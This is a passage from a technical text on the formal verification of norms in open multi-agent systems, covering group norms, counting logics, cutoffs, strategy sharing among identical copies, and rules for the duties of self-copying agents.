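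### Whom a norm binds

Whether a newcomer brings new duties with it depends on how the norms pick out their bearers. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, write bearers as set expressions. An expression can list agents by name, describe them, or restrict the size of the group, and designers can combine expressions with operations such as union and complement. To find out whom a norm binds, we evaluate its expression for the agents that are present. Suppose agent c joins a and b in the shared log example:

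| Expression | With a and b present | With a, b and c present |
|---|---|---|
| the agents named a and b | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| every agent with write access (all have it) | {a, b} | {a, b, c} |
| every agent except a | {b} | {b, c} |
| any group of two agents | {a, b} | {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} |

When a norm addresses groups of a given size, the number of groups it applies to can grow quickly as agents join. In an example from Aldewereld and colleagues, a norm forbids groups of more than three children to enter a shop together. It applies to no groups when there are three children, six when there are five, and 848 when there are ten.

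These groups overlap, and earlier sections showed that overlapping bearers can have conflicting duties. Suppose every pair of agents must ensure that at least one of them writes to a log, and all the agents together must keep the log uncorrupted, but two writes corrupt it. Two agents can fulfil both duties if one writes and the other waits. With three agents, a, b and c, every pair contains a writer only if at least two agents write, and that corrupts the log. Each pair can still fulfil its own duty, and b can fulfil the duties of {a, b} and {b, c} at once by writing. The conflict appears only when we also include the duty of {a, c} and the duty to protect the log.

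Departures affect the three forms of address differently. If agent a leaves, nobody is left to carry out a norm that names a. A norm that requires every agent with write access to write imposes one fewer duty. If all such agents leave, it imposes none, so nobody can violate it. But a norm that requires the agents with write access, as a group, to get the log updated then falls on the empty coalition, which can guarantee only what will happen anyway.

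### Who acts and who answers for it

A description such as "the members of the team" still doesn't determine which of them has to act. Aldewereld and colleagues therefore attach three sets of agents to each norm: the addressees, to whom it applies, the actors, who must do what it requires, and the responsible agents, who take the blame if it isn't done. If the law requires children under 16 to attend school, the children are the addressees and the actors, but their parents are responsible. Combining three kinds of actor with three kinds of responsibility gives nine kinds of group norm:

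| | Each member takes the blame | A representative takes the blame | The group takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each member acts** | reviewers must return their reviews on time | employees must do a task, and management answers for failures | every child must clean their own table, or the class misses its break |
| **A representative acts** | the leader must submit the report, or each student fails | the secretary must take minutes, and the chair answers for them | the child who broke the flowerpot must confess, or the class misses its break |
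| **The group acts together** | more than three children may not enter the shop together | the doctoral students must pack their supervisor's things, or the supervisor takes the blame | the children must clean the classroom together, or the class misses its break |

Whether norms can be jointly satisfied depends on who has to act, not on who is blamed, since blame does not change what any agent can do. If each member has to act, every newcomer adds a duty. If a representative acts for the group, a newcomer adds no duties, but the group depends on the representative staying. If the group has to act together, the number of duties stays the same. A newcomer can do nothing if the norm only requires the group to produce a result, but not if everyone has to take part at the same moment.

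Aldewereld and colleagues require that a representative who answers for what others do have power over them. If a manager represents the employees, an agent that joins from another company may fit the description of an employee without being under her power, so she could take the blame for an agent she can't direct.

### How many agents a rulebook can hold

Suppose every agent must write to the log once within the first k rounds, and the agents together must never corrupt it. The log has one slot per round, so two writes in the same round corrupt it. If n agents are present from the start, they can jointly satisfy these duties exactly when n ≤ k. If n ≤ k, we can number the agents and have agent i write in round i. If n > k, at least two agents have to write in the same round.

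A designer who tests ten rounds with two, five or ten agents finds no problem, but adding an eleventh agent makes the rules impossible to follow, even though that agent has the same abilities and duty as the others.

More agents can also help. Suppose each agent may write at most once and the log must never go stale during the k rounds. The agents must then make k separate writes, so n must be at least k. If we combine this rulebook with the first one, the duties are jointly satisfiable only when n = k, so a single arrival or departure makes them unsatisfiable.

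### An unknown number and a changing number

In what computer scientists call a parameterised system, the designer doesn't know how many agents there will be, but the number stays the same once the system starts. In an open system, agents also join and leave while it runs. The condition n ≤ k is enough to determine whether the norms can be jointly satisfied in a parameterised system, but not in an open one.

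Suppose k is 5, three agents are present from the start, and two more arrive just before round 5. The two newcomers can't both write, because only one slot is left, even though there are as many rounds as agents. If nobody leaves, the duties are jointly satisfiable exactly when, for every round r, the number of agents whose first chance to write is in round r or later is at most k − r + 1, the number of rounds that remain. The agents don't have to predict arrivals. If one agent that still has a duty to write does so in every round where there is such an agent, they will all comply whenever that is possible.

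The total number of agents doesn't need a limit if each agent must instead write within k rounds of its own arrival. One agent can arrive in every round forever, since each can write immediately. But if two arrive in every round, the backlog grows until an agent misses its deadline, however large k is. The designer therefore has to limit the rate of arrivals instead.

The rulebook must specify whether an agent's duty lapses or counts as violated at the deadline if the agent leaves before it has written. Aldewereld and colleagues evaluate their expressions against a given set of agents, so the designer still has to choose whether to use the set present at the start, at the deadline or in between. If duties lapse on departure, six agents with five slots can comply once one leaves without having written, but agents can also escape their duties by leaving.

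### Agents that the designer does not control

So far we have assumed that all the agents cooperate. Suppose now that n agents are controllable, meaning that they follow a joint strategy chosen by the designer, and m are uncontrollable and may do anything open to them. With one slot and one round, the controllable agents can guarantee the following:

| Result | They can guarantee it exactly when | How |
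|---|---|---|
| the log is not stale | n ≥ 1 | one of them writes |
| the log is not corrupted | m ≤ 1 | all of them wait |
| the log is updated (exactly one agent writes) | n ≥ 1 and m = 0 | one writes and the rest wait |

A single outsider can defeat the last guarantee, just as agent a could not guarantee an update while agent b was free to write or wait. Adding controllable agents or giving them more time doesn't help, because the outsider's choices might spoil every round.

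With one outsider, the controllable agents can prevent either a stale log or a corrupted one, but they can't guarantee that they will prevent both. The duties are still jointly satisfiable, since the outsider may cooperate. With s slots, the controllable agents can prevent corruption exactly when m ≤ s, so a designer can restore this guarantee by adding slots or limiting how many outside agents may connect.

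The earlier results on partial compliance identified which agents in a known set had to comply. These limits are similar but depend only on how many agents comply, so they apply to systems of any size.

### Counting actions instead of naming agents

The table of joint actions grows with every agent we add. De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, replace it with conditions on how many agents take each action. Their systems are homogeneous, because every agent has the same actions with the same effects, and dynamic, because the number of agents may change at every step. We can model the shared log as follows:

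1. Give each action a counter. The log needs one counter, x, for the number of agents that write in a round.
2. Write a guard for each transition, which is a condition on the counters. From any state, the log becomes stale if x = 0, updated if x = 1 and corrupted if x > 1. Exactly one guard must hold for each possible count, so the next state is always determined.
3. Give every agent an idle action in every state, and leave it out of the guards. Waiting is the idle action here. An agent that idles has the same effect on the log as an agent that isn't there.
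4. Divide the agents into controllable and uncontrollable ones.

The guards are written in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers from 0 upwards with addition, equality and order. It allows conditions such as "at least twice as many agents read as write", but not multiplying two counters. Because of this limit, a program can decide whether any given statement in it is true. The log's three guards apply to any number of agents.

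The logic adapts ATL, but in place of named agents its operator contains two numbers: ⟨⟨n, m⟩⟩Xφ is true if n controllable agents can guarantee φ in the next state against m uncontrollable ones. For the log, ⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩X (not corrupted) is true and ⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩X (updated) is false. We can also quantify over the numbers:

∀m ⟨⟨1, m⟩⟩X (not stale)

This formula is true, because one controllable agent can keep the log from going stale by writing, however many outsiders there are.

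The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose a motion passes if more agents vote for it than against it. For every number m of uncontrollable voters, some number n of controllable voters can outvote them, so ∀m ∃n ⟨⟨n, m⟩⟩X (passed) is true. But no single n is enough for every m, so ∃n ∀m ⟨⟨n, m⟩⟩X (passed) is false. In De Masellis and Goranko's main example, defenders protect a fortress with several entry points. A large enough garrison at one point can hold that point against any number of invaders, so the stronger formula, with a fixed n, is also true there.

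De Masellis and Goranko prove that guarantees of this kind are monotonic. If n controllable agents can guarantee a result against m uncontrollable ones, the result can still be guaranteed with more controllable agents or fewer uncontrollable ones. The extra controllable agents can idle, and m uncontrollable agents could already act like a smaller group if some of them idled. The set of agents can therefore change from step to step without affecting the guarantee, as long as at least n controllable agents and at most m uncontrollable ones are present.

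Monotonicity applies to a fixed aim, so it is consistent with the first example, in which an extra agent made the duties impossible to fulfil even though everyone cooperated. If the norm is that every agent must write, a newcomer changes the aim, because it must write too and can't idle for all k rounds. A controllable newcomer can't weaken what the others can guarantee, but its own duty can make the norms impossible to satisfy together.

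### Turning a guarantee into arithmetic

To check a guarantee for the next state, a program translates it into a statement of Presburger arithmetic. Let k now be the number of controllable agents that write, and l the number of uncontrollable agents that write. The controllable agents can guarantee an uncorrupted log exactly when

∃k ≤ n ∀l ≤ m: k + l ≤ 1

The agents that don't write are idle. The best choice of k is 0 and the worst case for l is m, so the statement reduces to m ≤ 1. For an updated log, we replace k + l ≤ 1 with k + l = 1. Then k must be 1 when l is 0 and 0 when l is 1, so no single k works if l can take both values. The statement is therefore true only if m = 0 and n ≥ 1. These are the limits in the table above.

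To check whether the agents can keep something true forever, the program starts with the set of all states in which it is true. It removes each state from which the controllable agents can't guarantee that the system stays in the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. It decides each removal with the same kind of arithmetic. The set can shrink at most as many times as there are states, so the method requires a finite number of states, but it doesn't require a limit on the number of agents.

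De Masellis and Goranko measure the complexity of model checking by the length of the guards rather than the number of agents. For a log with a million slots, the guard needs a number only twenty binary digits long. In the worst case, model checking for the full logic is in Σ₃ᴱˣᴾ, a class that allows exponential time and a few alternations between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". Model checking is NP-complete if the number of either controllable or uncontrollable agents is fixed or bounded, and P-complete if the number of actions is also fixed or bounded.

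Their paper concerns strategies, not norms, but the same arithmetic can test a rulebook for every population size at once. Suppose all n agents are controllable. A duty of every agent to write becomes x = n, and the duty to keep the log uncorrupted becomes x ≤ 1. The duties are jointly satisfiable for one round exactly when

∃x ≤ n: x = n and x ≤ 1

This simplifies to n ≤ 1. If x is the number of writers, the rule that any two agents must include a writer becomes x ≥ n − 1, which together with x ≤ 1 gives n ≤ 2. The designer can use these bounds to see exactly which population sizes can satisfy the rules.

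### What interchangeable agents leave out

Counting treats agents as interchangeable, so we can write a norm for some number of agents but not for agent a specifically. The original conflict over the log arose partly because a and b were bearers individually and also members of a pair, and a model that records only numbers can't represent that structure.

De Masellis and Goranko describe an extension with several types of agent, each with its own actions and counters. To use it for norms, we could treat agents as the same type if they fit the same descriptions in the rulebook. A rulebook with d descriptions then needs at most 2ᵈ types, however many agents there are. This works well for rules about drivers, reviewers or agents with write access, but badly for a long list of individual promises, because each named agent would need its own type.

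The model doesn't record what each agent has done, either. Suppose every agent must write once within k rounds. The states can include the number of successful writes so far, but three writes by one agent look the same as one write by each of three agents. A designer who controls all the agents can tell a different one to write each time. If she controls only some of them, she can't tell from the model which of the others still have to write.

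### Following individual agents through an open system

Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, track agents individually, giving each its own local state and a new identity when it joins. All agents follow the same template, which specifies what they may do in each local state. A separate component, the environment, represents everything else. Agents may join or leave at any moment, and each run may involve any finite number of them.

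Their formulas use indices that range over the agents and an operator K for knowledge. In one example, trains share a tunnel that can hold only one of them, and a controller operates a light at the entrance. The formula

∀i, j: always (if i is in the tunnel, i knows that j is not in the tunnel)

covers every pair of different trains that may ever join. "Always" means at every moment of every possible run.

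The formulas describe what happens on every run if the agents follow the template. Unlike ATL, they have no operator for what a coalition could achieve. A designer can use them to check whether a given protocol makes every agent fulfil its duties. A failed check doesn't show that the duties conflict, because another protocol may still succeed.

The train example also shows how an agent's departure can leave a duty unfulfilled. The designers might require that whenever the light is red, it eventually turns green. Kouvaros and colleagues explain that this fails in the open system because the controller changes the red light only when a train exits the tunnel. If a train leaves the system while it is in the tunnel, the light stays red forever, and the controller can't fulfil its duty without the missing train. In their first sketch of the model, the light can also stay red because a train may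 wait in the tunnel forever. The designers could fix the problem of departing trains by having the controller reset the light when it loses contact with a train, provided that a lost connection reliably means the tunnel is empty.

### Why no program can check every case

For these open systems, no algorithm can answer every model-checking question. Kouvaros and colleagues prove this using lossy counter machines, which are theoretical computers that store a few whole numbers, raise and lower them, and sometimes lose part of a number. An open system can simulate such a machine by storing each number as the number of agents in a certain local state. The environment raises the number by recruiting an unused agent, and the number falls when an agent in that state leaves. No algorithm can decide for every lossy counter machine whether it always halts, whatever state it starts from. An algorithm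 that could check every open system could also decide this.

Even when the number of agents stays fixed during each run, checking a system for every possible number of agents is also undecidable in general, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) note in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*.

Kouvaros and colleagues reduce the case where the number of agents changes to the case where it is fixed, for the classes of system they study. They add two local states to the template, one for agents that have not yet joined and one for agents that have left. A run in which agents come and go then corresponds to a run with a fixed number of agents, some of which are inactive part of the time. This works because only finitely many agents join in any one run. The idle action plays a similar role in De Masellis and Goranko's models.

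These models avoid undecidability because the system has finitely many states and its agents have no local states. The number of agents that write in one round affects the next state, but the agents can't store an ever-growing number, so they can't simulate a counter machine.

Kouvaros and colleagues keep the local states and restrict how agents affect each other. In a collective system, agents react to which actions occur but not to how many agents take them, and an agent can't detect whether any other agent has taken the same action it took. Checking is decidable for this class, which suits some robot swarms. The shared log falls outside the class because two writes must have a different effect from one. Kouvaros and colleagues also exclude protocols that let only one agent at a time use a resource.

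In an interleaved system, only one kind of action occurs at a time: a single agent acts alone, a single agent acts with the environment, or everyone takes the same action. Checking these systems is still undecidable in general, but a program can sometimes do it using a cutoff.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents, c, large enough to produce every relevant kind of behaviour. If c is a cutoff, a formula is true with c agents exactly when it is true with every larger number. A program can then check the systems with up to c agents one by one, and the results hold for all sizes.

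In the log examples, we need to check at most two outsiders to find out whether the controllable agents can prevent corruption, because these agents fail against two and a third outsider can't help them. When every agent has to write within k rounds, the answer changes between k and k + 1 agents, so we have to check up to k + 1. Testing a system with only a few agents is therefore not enough unless someone has shown that this number is a cutoff for that system.

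Cutoffs don't always exist, and a cutoff for a fixed number of agents may not work once agents can join during the run. A newcomer might start in a state that all the others have left, making new behaviour possible. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the cutoff still works if newcomers must wait for the next action that all agents take together, and if that action puts them in the same state as the others. A designer could build this into a protocol by admitting agents only at the start of a phase.

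Their procedure first tries existing methods on the template with the two added states. If these give no answer, it looks for a cutoff and checks the condition on newcomers. If this also fails, it returns no result, but any answer it does return is correct.

The tool MCMAS-OP implements the methods and was tested on two small examples. In the first, it confirmed three properties of robots on a track with four positions, using a model with 1.49 million reachable states that took 30 seconds to build. In the second, a train model with only 45 reachable states, it confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together and found the failure of the light. The examples show that the methods work, but they are too small to show how well the methods would handle a long rulebook.

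| Approach | What it restricts | What the program can settle |
|---|---|---|
| De Masellis and Goranko | agents are interchangeable and have no local states | every question in the logic, in a finite model |
| Kouvaros and colleagues, collective systems | agents can't detect others that act as they do | every question in the logic |
| Kouvaros and colleagues, interleaved systems | one kind of action occurs at a time | some questions, for example if it finds a suitable cutoff |

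Other methods have different limits. Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio (2015), in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, show that under specific conditions a finite model can stand in for an open system. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) covers only safety, meaning whether the system can ever reach a bad state. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) avoids cutoffs, which usually must be tailored to each class of system, but its fully automatic method may never finish.

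### Adding norms

Neither De Masellis and Goranko's logic nor that of Kouvaros and colleagues has an operator for obligation, so a designer has to translate each norm into a condition on counters or runs. The set expressions of Aldewereld and colleagues could supply part of what is missing, because they determine which agents bear a norm in any given population. Combining them with counters would take some work, since counters can't name individual agents as the expressions do.

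Another way to deal with a changing population is to design new norms while the system runs. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this online design from offline design, which happens before the system runs, and notes that some researchers study norms that evolve. An online method doesn't need a proof for every possible number of agents. It can produce new norms when the population changes, but the agents then have to learn them in time to follow them.

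A simpler precaution is to run the test whenever an agent asks to join. In the first example, the system would admit a newcomer only if the agents that still have to write, including the newcomer, don't outnumber the remaining rounds. Each test covers only one population, so it works even when it is undecidable whether the norms can be satisfied at every population size. It doesn't protect against departures, because an agent can crash without warning. When duties depend on having enough agents, as in the rulebook that needs k separate writes, the designer also needs spare agents that can take over.

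## Identical copies and agents that create agents

An operator who wants spare agents often starts more copies of a program that already works. The limits on numbers from the previous section apply to copies too, but copying raises two further problems. We have assumed that agents choose independently, but copies of one program may all make the same choice. Some agents may also be able to start copies themselves, so the size of the population would depend on what the agents do.

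### Copies that choose alike

Suppose agents a and b in the shared log example run the same deterministic program, which always takes the same action when it has the same information. If a and b also have the same information, only two of the four joint actions remain:

| a | b | The log |
|---|---|---|
| writes | writes | corrupted |
| waits | waits | stale |

We repaired the original rulebook by requiring a to write and b to wait. Two independent agents can follow the repaired rulebook, but these two copies can't. The copies also can't fulfil a duty, assigned to them as a pair, to have exactly one of them write.

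The program can ensure that a writes, and it can ensure that b waits, but a can't write while b waits. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about separate bearers, even though {a} and {b} have no members in common, because the proof of that result assumes independence, which fails here.

We can recover the result by counting programs instead of copies. If a and b both run program P, then P makes a single choice for both, so P has the duties of both. The duties of several bearers are jointly satisfiable if no two bearers contain copies of the same program, different programs choose independently, and each bearer's programs can guarantee that the bearer fulfils its duty.

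Copies that choose alike can take only some of the joint actions available to independent agents, so independent agents can satisfy any set of duties that the copies can. But choosing alike can guarantee some results. In an earlier example, two agents exchanged data in an old or a new format, and the exchange failed if their formats differed. Copies always use the same format, so if their program selects the new one, the exchange succeeds and has the best outcome.

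### Requiring agents to share a strategy

*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) extends ATL* with sharing constraints, each of which lists pairs of agents that must use the same strategy. A strategy here is a rule that selects an action based on all the states so far. Every agent sees the same states, so agents that share a strategy take the same action at every step.

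In a simplified notation, we can write the constraint after the coalition. For the log:

- ⟨⟨{a, b}⟩⟩X (updated) is true.
- ⟨⟨{a, b}, a = b⟩⟩X (updated) is false.
- ⟨⟨{a, b}, a = b⟩⟩F (updated) is also false. More time doesn't help, because both agents remember the same history and so keep making the same choice.

A constraint can also apply to agents outside the coalition. In the example with two data formats, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X (formats match) is false, but ⟨⟨∅, a = b⟩⟩X (formats match) is true.

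A coalition must contain both agents in a pair or neither, so the logic can't express what a could guarantee alone while b copies it. This restriction seems sensible because, if we credited each agent with its copy's matching action, a could guarantee that both write and b could guarantee that both wait. Two separate coalitions could then guarantee contradictory results, which coalition logic rules out.

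The full logic can compare different courses of events, so a designer can check whether sharing a strategy slows the agents down. Beutner and Finkbeiner give a formula for a team of robots that is true if they can reach their target with a shared strategy at least as fast as they could without one. In another example, a scheduler and two workers can start a job one step sooner if both workers request it than if only one does. Sharing a strategy would not slow these workers down, since the fastest plan has both of them make the request, whereas in the log example it makes the aim unreachable.

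Model checking for this logic is decidable, but its worst-case complexity grows very quickly with the number of courses of events that a formula compares. The test for joint satisfiability needs only one course of events, so its worst-case complexity is no higher than that of ATL*, which is doubly exponential. For duties due in the next state, a simpler method is to delete every row of the table in which copies act differently, then look for a remaining row that fulfils all the duties.

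A designer may not know how closely the copies' choices will match. Copies of a language model often receive different inputs and select their words partly at random, so they may act alike in one situation and differently in another. A cautious designer can assume that her own copies share a strategy and that outside agents choose independently. If her copies can all fulfil their duties by acting alike, they can still do so when they are also able to act differently. A guarantee that holds against independent outsiders also holds against outsiders that all act alike.

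### Interchangeable agents are not always identical

The counting models described earlier make a different assumption, that agents are interchangeable. In *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013), each agent has a role, and the next state depends only on how many agents in each role choose each action. If there is only one role, any two coalitions of the same size have the same power over the next state. *Playing with Norms* (Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) calls such systems homogeneous. Agents in a homogeneous system can still choose independently. The log is homogeneous because it doesn't matter which agent writes, but two independent agents can update it and two identical copies can't.

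Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak describe a jazz trio in which Keith, Gary and Jack can each play the piano, the double bass or the drums, or stay idle. The concert starts if each instrument has a player, no matter who plays which. Three independent players can start it in six ways. If the players were identical copies with the same information, they would all choose the same instrument and the concert would never start.

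Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak also add norms to these systems. Their simple norms work like the social laws described earlier, which leave each agent at least one legal action in every state. They note that all the agents can therefore always comply with such a norm at once. This conclusion also depends on the agents being independent. Suppose a norm requires Keith to play the piano, Gary the bass and Jack the drums. Each player has a legal action, but three identical copies can't all comply.

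Both assumptions make the test cheaper to run. Suppose 30 agents can each write or wait:

| How the agents are related | Cases to check in each state |
|---|---|
| any agent may have different effects | 2³⁰, or about a billion |
| interchangeable but independent | 31, one for each number of writers |
| identical copies with the same information | 2 |

We can adapt the arithmetic of De Masellis and Goranko to identical copies. With n independent agents, the number of writers x can be anything from 0 to n. With n copies of one program, x must be 0 or n. The copies can therefore fulfil a duty to have exactly one writer only if

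∃x: (x = 0 or x = n) and x = 1

which simplifies to n = 1. If the population contains copies of several programs, and different programs choose independently, exactly one agent can write only if some program runs in a single copy.

### Random choices

Identical copies can act differently if their program makes random choices. Suppose each of n copies writes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one writes is

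np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

because any of the n copies may be the writer and the other n − 1 must all wait. The derivative with respect to p is n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²(1 − np), so the chance is greatest when p = 1/n. It is then

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

| Copies | Exactly one writes | None writes | Two or more write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| very many | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

When identical copies make random choices, a duty to have exactly one writer is satisfiable because some combination of those choices fulfils it. But the copies can't guarantee that outcome, even though they all cooperate.

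Whether repetition helps depends on the duty. Ten copies that try for ten rounds have a better than 99% chance of updating the log at least once. They also have about a 95% chance of corrupting it at least once, so repetition is a poor method if they must never corrupt it. A lower probability of writing makes corruption rarer but leaves the log stale more often. If each copy writes with probability 0.01, two or more write in only 0.4% of rounds, but exactly one writes in about 9%, and the log is stale in the remaining 90%. The best probability depends on how much worse a corrupted log is than a stale one.

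The copies' random choices must also be independent. If an operator copies a running program together with the state of its random number generator, the copies will draw the same numbers and act alike again.

### Telling copies apart

A more reliable solution is to give each copy a different number. The program can then contain the rule "write if your number is 1, and otherwise wait". The copies still run the same program, but they no longer have the same information.

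If every copy has its own number, one program can produce any joint action, because it can specify a separate action for each number. The designer can then use the full table and the tests for independent agents.

In Beutner and Finkbeiner's logic, a strategy depends only on past states, not on which agent uses it. We can still represent numbered copies by adding an action called "follow your number", which makes agent 1 write and agent 2 wait. Both agents take the same action, as the sharing constraint requires, and agent 1's write updates the log.

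Other differences between the copies' inputs can serve the same purpose, but only if they are certain to exist. If two copies run on different servers, each can use the name of its server. Readings from two temperature sensors are less reliable because they may be the same.

Copies can also use random choices to become different. Suppose two copies each choose at random whether to write, repeating this until exactly one does. If each remembers what it did, the program can make the one that wrote wait next time, and they can take turns after that. They risk corrupting the log only until the first success.

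Numbers may stop being unique when agents copy themselves. A new copy has its parent's memory, including the parent's number, so the copying procedure has to give the copy a new number. If two agents copy themselves at the same time and both use the next free number, their copies will have the same number. Agents can avoid this without communicating by using strings of digits. When an agent copies itself, it adds a 0 to the end of its own string and gives the copy the old string with a 1 at the end. Starting from one agent with an empty string, the first copying gives 0 and 1, and if both agents copy themselves again, the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. No two agents ever have the same string if every copy is made this way.

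### Creating agents as an action

So far, this section has covered copies that already exist. If agents can make copies, their choices determine who will have duties later.

No formal work seems to combine norms with agents that copy themselves or create other agents. The nearest is *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (2014), which describes how one agent can distribute its powers among new agents that replace it. The formula ⟨i ⊑ Γ⟩φ is true if agent i can distribute its powers among the members of Γ so that φ then holds. The formula [i ⊑ Γ]φ is true if φ holds however i's powers are distributed.

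Suppose agent b can only wait, so that a alone determines whether the log is updated. Agent a could hand over to two new agents, c and d, so that the log is updated only if both press a key. Neither could then guarantee an update alone, but they could do so together:

⟨a ⊑ {c, d}⟩ (¬⟨⟨{c}⟩⟩X (updated) ∧ ¬⟨⟨{d}⟩⟩X (updated) ∧ ⟨⟨{c, d}⟩⟩X (updated))

In this logic, the new agents acting together can produce exactly the effects that the old agent could. Delegation therefore never changes what all the agents together can bring about. If the duties concern only the states of the system and their contents stay the same, delegation can't create or remove a conflict between them, although it may leave an agent unable to fulfil its duty alone.

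Copying is different because the copy adds its powers to those of the original. For example, an agent and its copy can together corrupt a log with one slot, which neither can do alone.

### Three rules for a copy's duties

A rulebook for agents that can copy themselves has to specify what happens to an agent's duties when it makes a copy. The three rules and the examples below are invented illustrations, not results from the literature.

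Suppose one agent starts alone, with a log that has one slot per round. It has to write to the log within three rounds, and it writes in round 1. In each round, every agent makes one copy of itself, which can act from the next round on. Copying doesn't use up a turn, so an agent can copy itself and write in the same round. Each copy has its own number, so the copies can make different choices.

| Rule | Who has to write | Writes required by the end of round 3, including the first |
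|---|---|---|
| a copy inherits its parent's duties in full | the original and every copy, each within three rounds of its creation | 8 |
| the lineage shares one set of duties | anyone among the original and its descendants | 1 |
| duties stay with the original | the original | 1 |

### When copies inherit every duty

Under the first rule, the duties soon outnumber the slots:

| Round | Copies made | Rounds in which they may write |
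|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4, 5 or 6 |

If the agents stop copying after round 2, the three copies can write in rounds 2, 3 and 4. If they copy again in round 3, the four new copies have only three slots, so they can't all write on time, even if every other agent waits. Including the earlier copies, seven copies have to share the five slots from round 2 to round 6.

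A longer deadline only delays the conflict. If each copy had 1,000 rounds in which to write, the agents would have made 1,023 copies by the end of round 10. All of those copies would have to write by round 1,010, but there are only 1,009 slots from round 2 through round 1,010.

The ordinary test for joint satisfiability doesn't detect this problem if we run it before round 1. It checks whether some joint strategy fulfils all the duties, and the rulebook passes because the first agent can write and never copy itself. In Hamblin's terms, the rulebook has strategic but not total quandary freeness, because the agents can reach a quandary by copying themselves without breaking any rule. A designer who lets agents create others should therefore test for total quandary freeness or forbid some of the copying.

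Inheritance causes this problem only for duties that use up something scarce, such as slots in a log. By contrast, if the original must not write, any number of copies can inherit the ban and obey it by waiting.

Limits on what each agent may do are also easy to evade under this rule. If each agent may write only once, an agent can make seven copies of itself, and the eight agents can write eight times in total while each obeys the limit.

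### When the lineage shares its duties

Under the second rule, the original and all its descendants form one group, which has the duties that the original had. One write by the group is enough, however many copies there are. If the original was allowed to write only once, the same limit applies to the whole group, so copying no longer gets around it.

However, the agents then have to coordinate. If eight identical copies have the same information and no numbers to tell them apart, either all eight write or none does, and both outcomes are failures. Even with numbers, they need a plan, as in the earlier account of groups' duties. In the simplest plan, the original writes and its descendants wait, but this fails if the original crashes. The plan should therefore also specify which agent takes over and how that agent learns that it has to.

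If every agent has only one parent, the lineages of two originals never share members. The result about separate bearers then applies to lineages, as long as they choose independently and each can guarantee that it fulfils its duties. But if two agents can jointly create a third, the new agent belongs to both lineages. Each lineage might rely on it to do a different thing at the same time, so their duties can conflict even though each lineage could fulfil its duties on its own.

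### When duties stay with the original

The third rule creates no new duties, so copying never increases the number of writes agents must make. But the copies have no duties and may take any action available to them, so for the purposes of a guarantee they are uncontrollable agents.

Under the earlier limits for such agents, one copy is enough to stop the original from guaranteeing an update, and two are enough to stop it from keeping a one-slot log uncorrupted. In the doubling example, there are three copies after round 2. More slots don't protect the log for long. With 100 slots, the original can prevent corruption against the 63 copies that exist after round 6, but not against the 127 that exist after round 7.

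The duties may still be jointly satisfiable, because the copies may choose to wait. A copy of a program that obeys the rules may also keep obeying them, but the rulebook doesn't require it to. If a guarantee must hold whatever the copies do, the safe assumption is that they are uncontrollable.

The rule also gives agents an easy way to avoid their duties. If agent a must not write, it can make a copy that writes. If agent a must finish a task, it can copy itself and shut down, leaving a copy that has all of its abilities but none of its duties. A rulebook that leaves duties with the original therefore needs additional norms about copying, such as a ban on creating an agent to do what its creator may not do.

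These rules don't have to apply to a whole rulebook. For the log, it seems best for each copy to inherit prohibitions in full, so that no copy is free to cause harm, and for the lineage to share tasks and quotas, so that these don't multiply. This combination must still be tested, because an inherited prohibition may leave nobody permitted to do a shared task. For example, if every copy inherits a ban on writing and the lineage has to update the log, nobody can update it without breaking the ban.

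### Limiting copies

A designer can also keep duties satisfiable by limiting copying. In the doubling example with full inheritance, it is enough to limit the whole population to one new copy per round. Each copy can write in the round after its creation, and the process can continue forever.

A limit on the copies each agent may make is less reliable, because copies inherit the right to make copies. If each agent may make only one copy in its lifetime, and makes it in its first round, there is one new copy per round and the duties can still be jointly satisfied. If each may make two, one in each of its first two rounds, the numbers of new copies in successive rounds are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. By the end of round 3 there are six copies for five slots, so the duties conflict in the same round as under unlimited doubling.

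A limit on the total number of copies must prevent two agents from both using the last permission. Agents can do this without communicating if the original agent starts with a budget of copies. Each time an agent copies itself, it uses one unit and divides the rest between itself and the copy, so the total number of copies never exceeds the original budget. In the doubling example, the duties remain satisfiable with a budget of five, however fast the agents use it, but may not with a budget of six.

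### Checking before each copy

Instead of setting a limit in advance, a designer can apply the earlier test for newcomers to copies, by requiring agents to ask a central checker before they make one. The checker adds the proposed copy and its duties to the current system and approves the request only if all the duties can still be fulfilled. Suppose that, in the doubling example, one agent with an outstanding duty writes in every round:

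1. In round 1, the checker approves the only request.
2. In round 2, the first copy writes. The checker approves both new requests, because the two copies can use any of the slots in rounds 3, 4 and 5.
3. In round 3, one of these copies writes and the other still has to. There are four new requests but only three slots in rounds 4, 5 and 6, one of which the earlier copy needs. The checker therefore approves two requests and refuses two.
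4. From round 4 on, each write makes room for one more copy, so the checker approves one request per round.

The checker must test simultaneous requests together. In round 3, each of the four requests would pass alone, because there would be only two outstanding duties and three slots, but all four together fail. The checker can test requests one at a time only if it counts the copies it has already approved.

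If the duties are satisfiable before a copy is made and the check succeeds, they remain satisfiable afterwards. But the agents still have to use their slots. If they all wait in round 4, three agents have to share the two slots in rounds 5 and 6, and one will miss its deadline.

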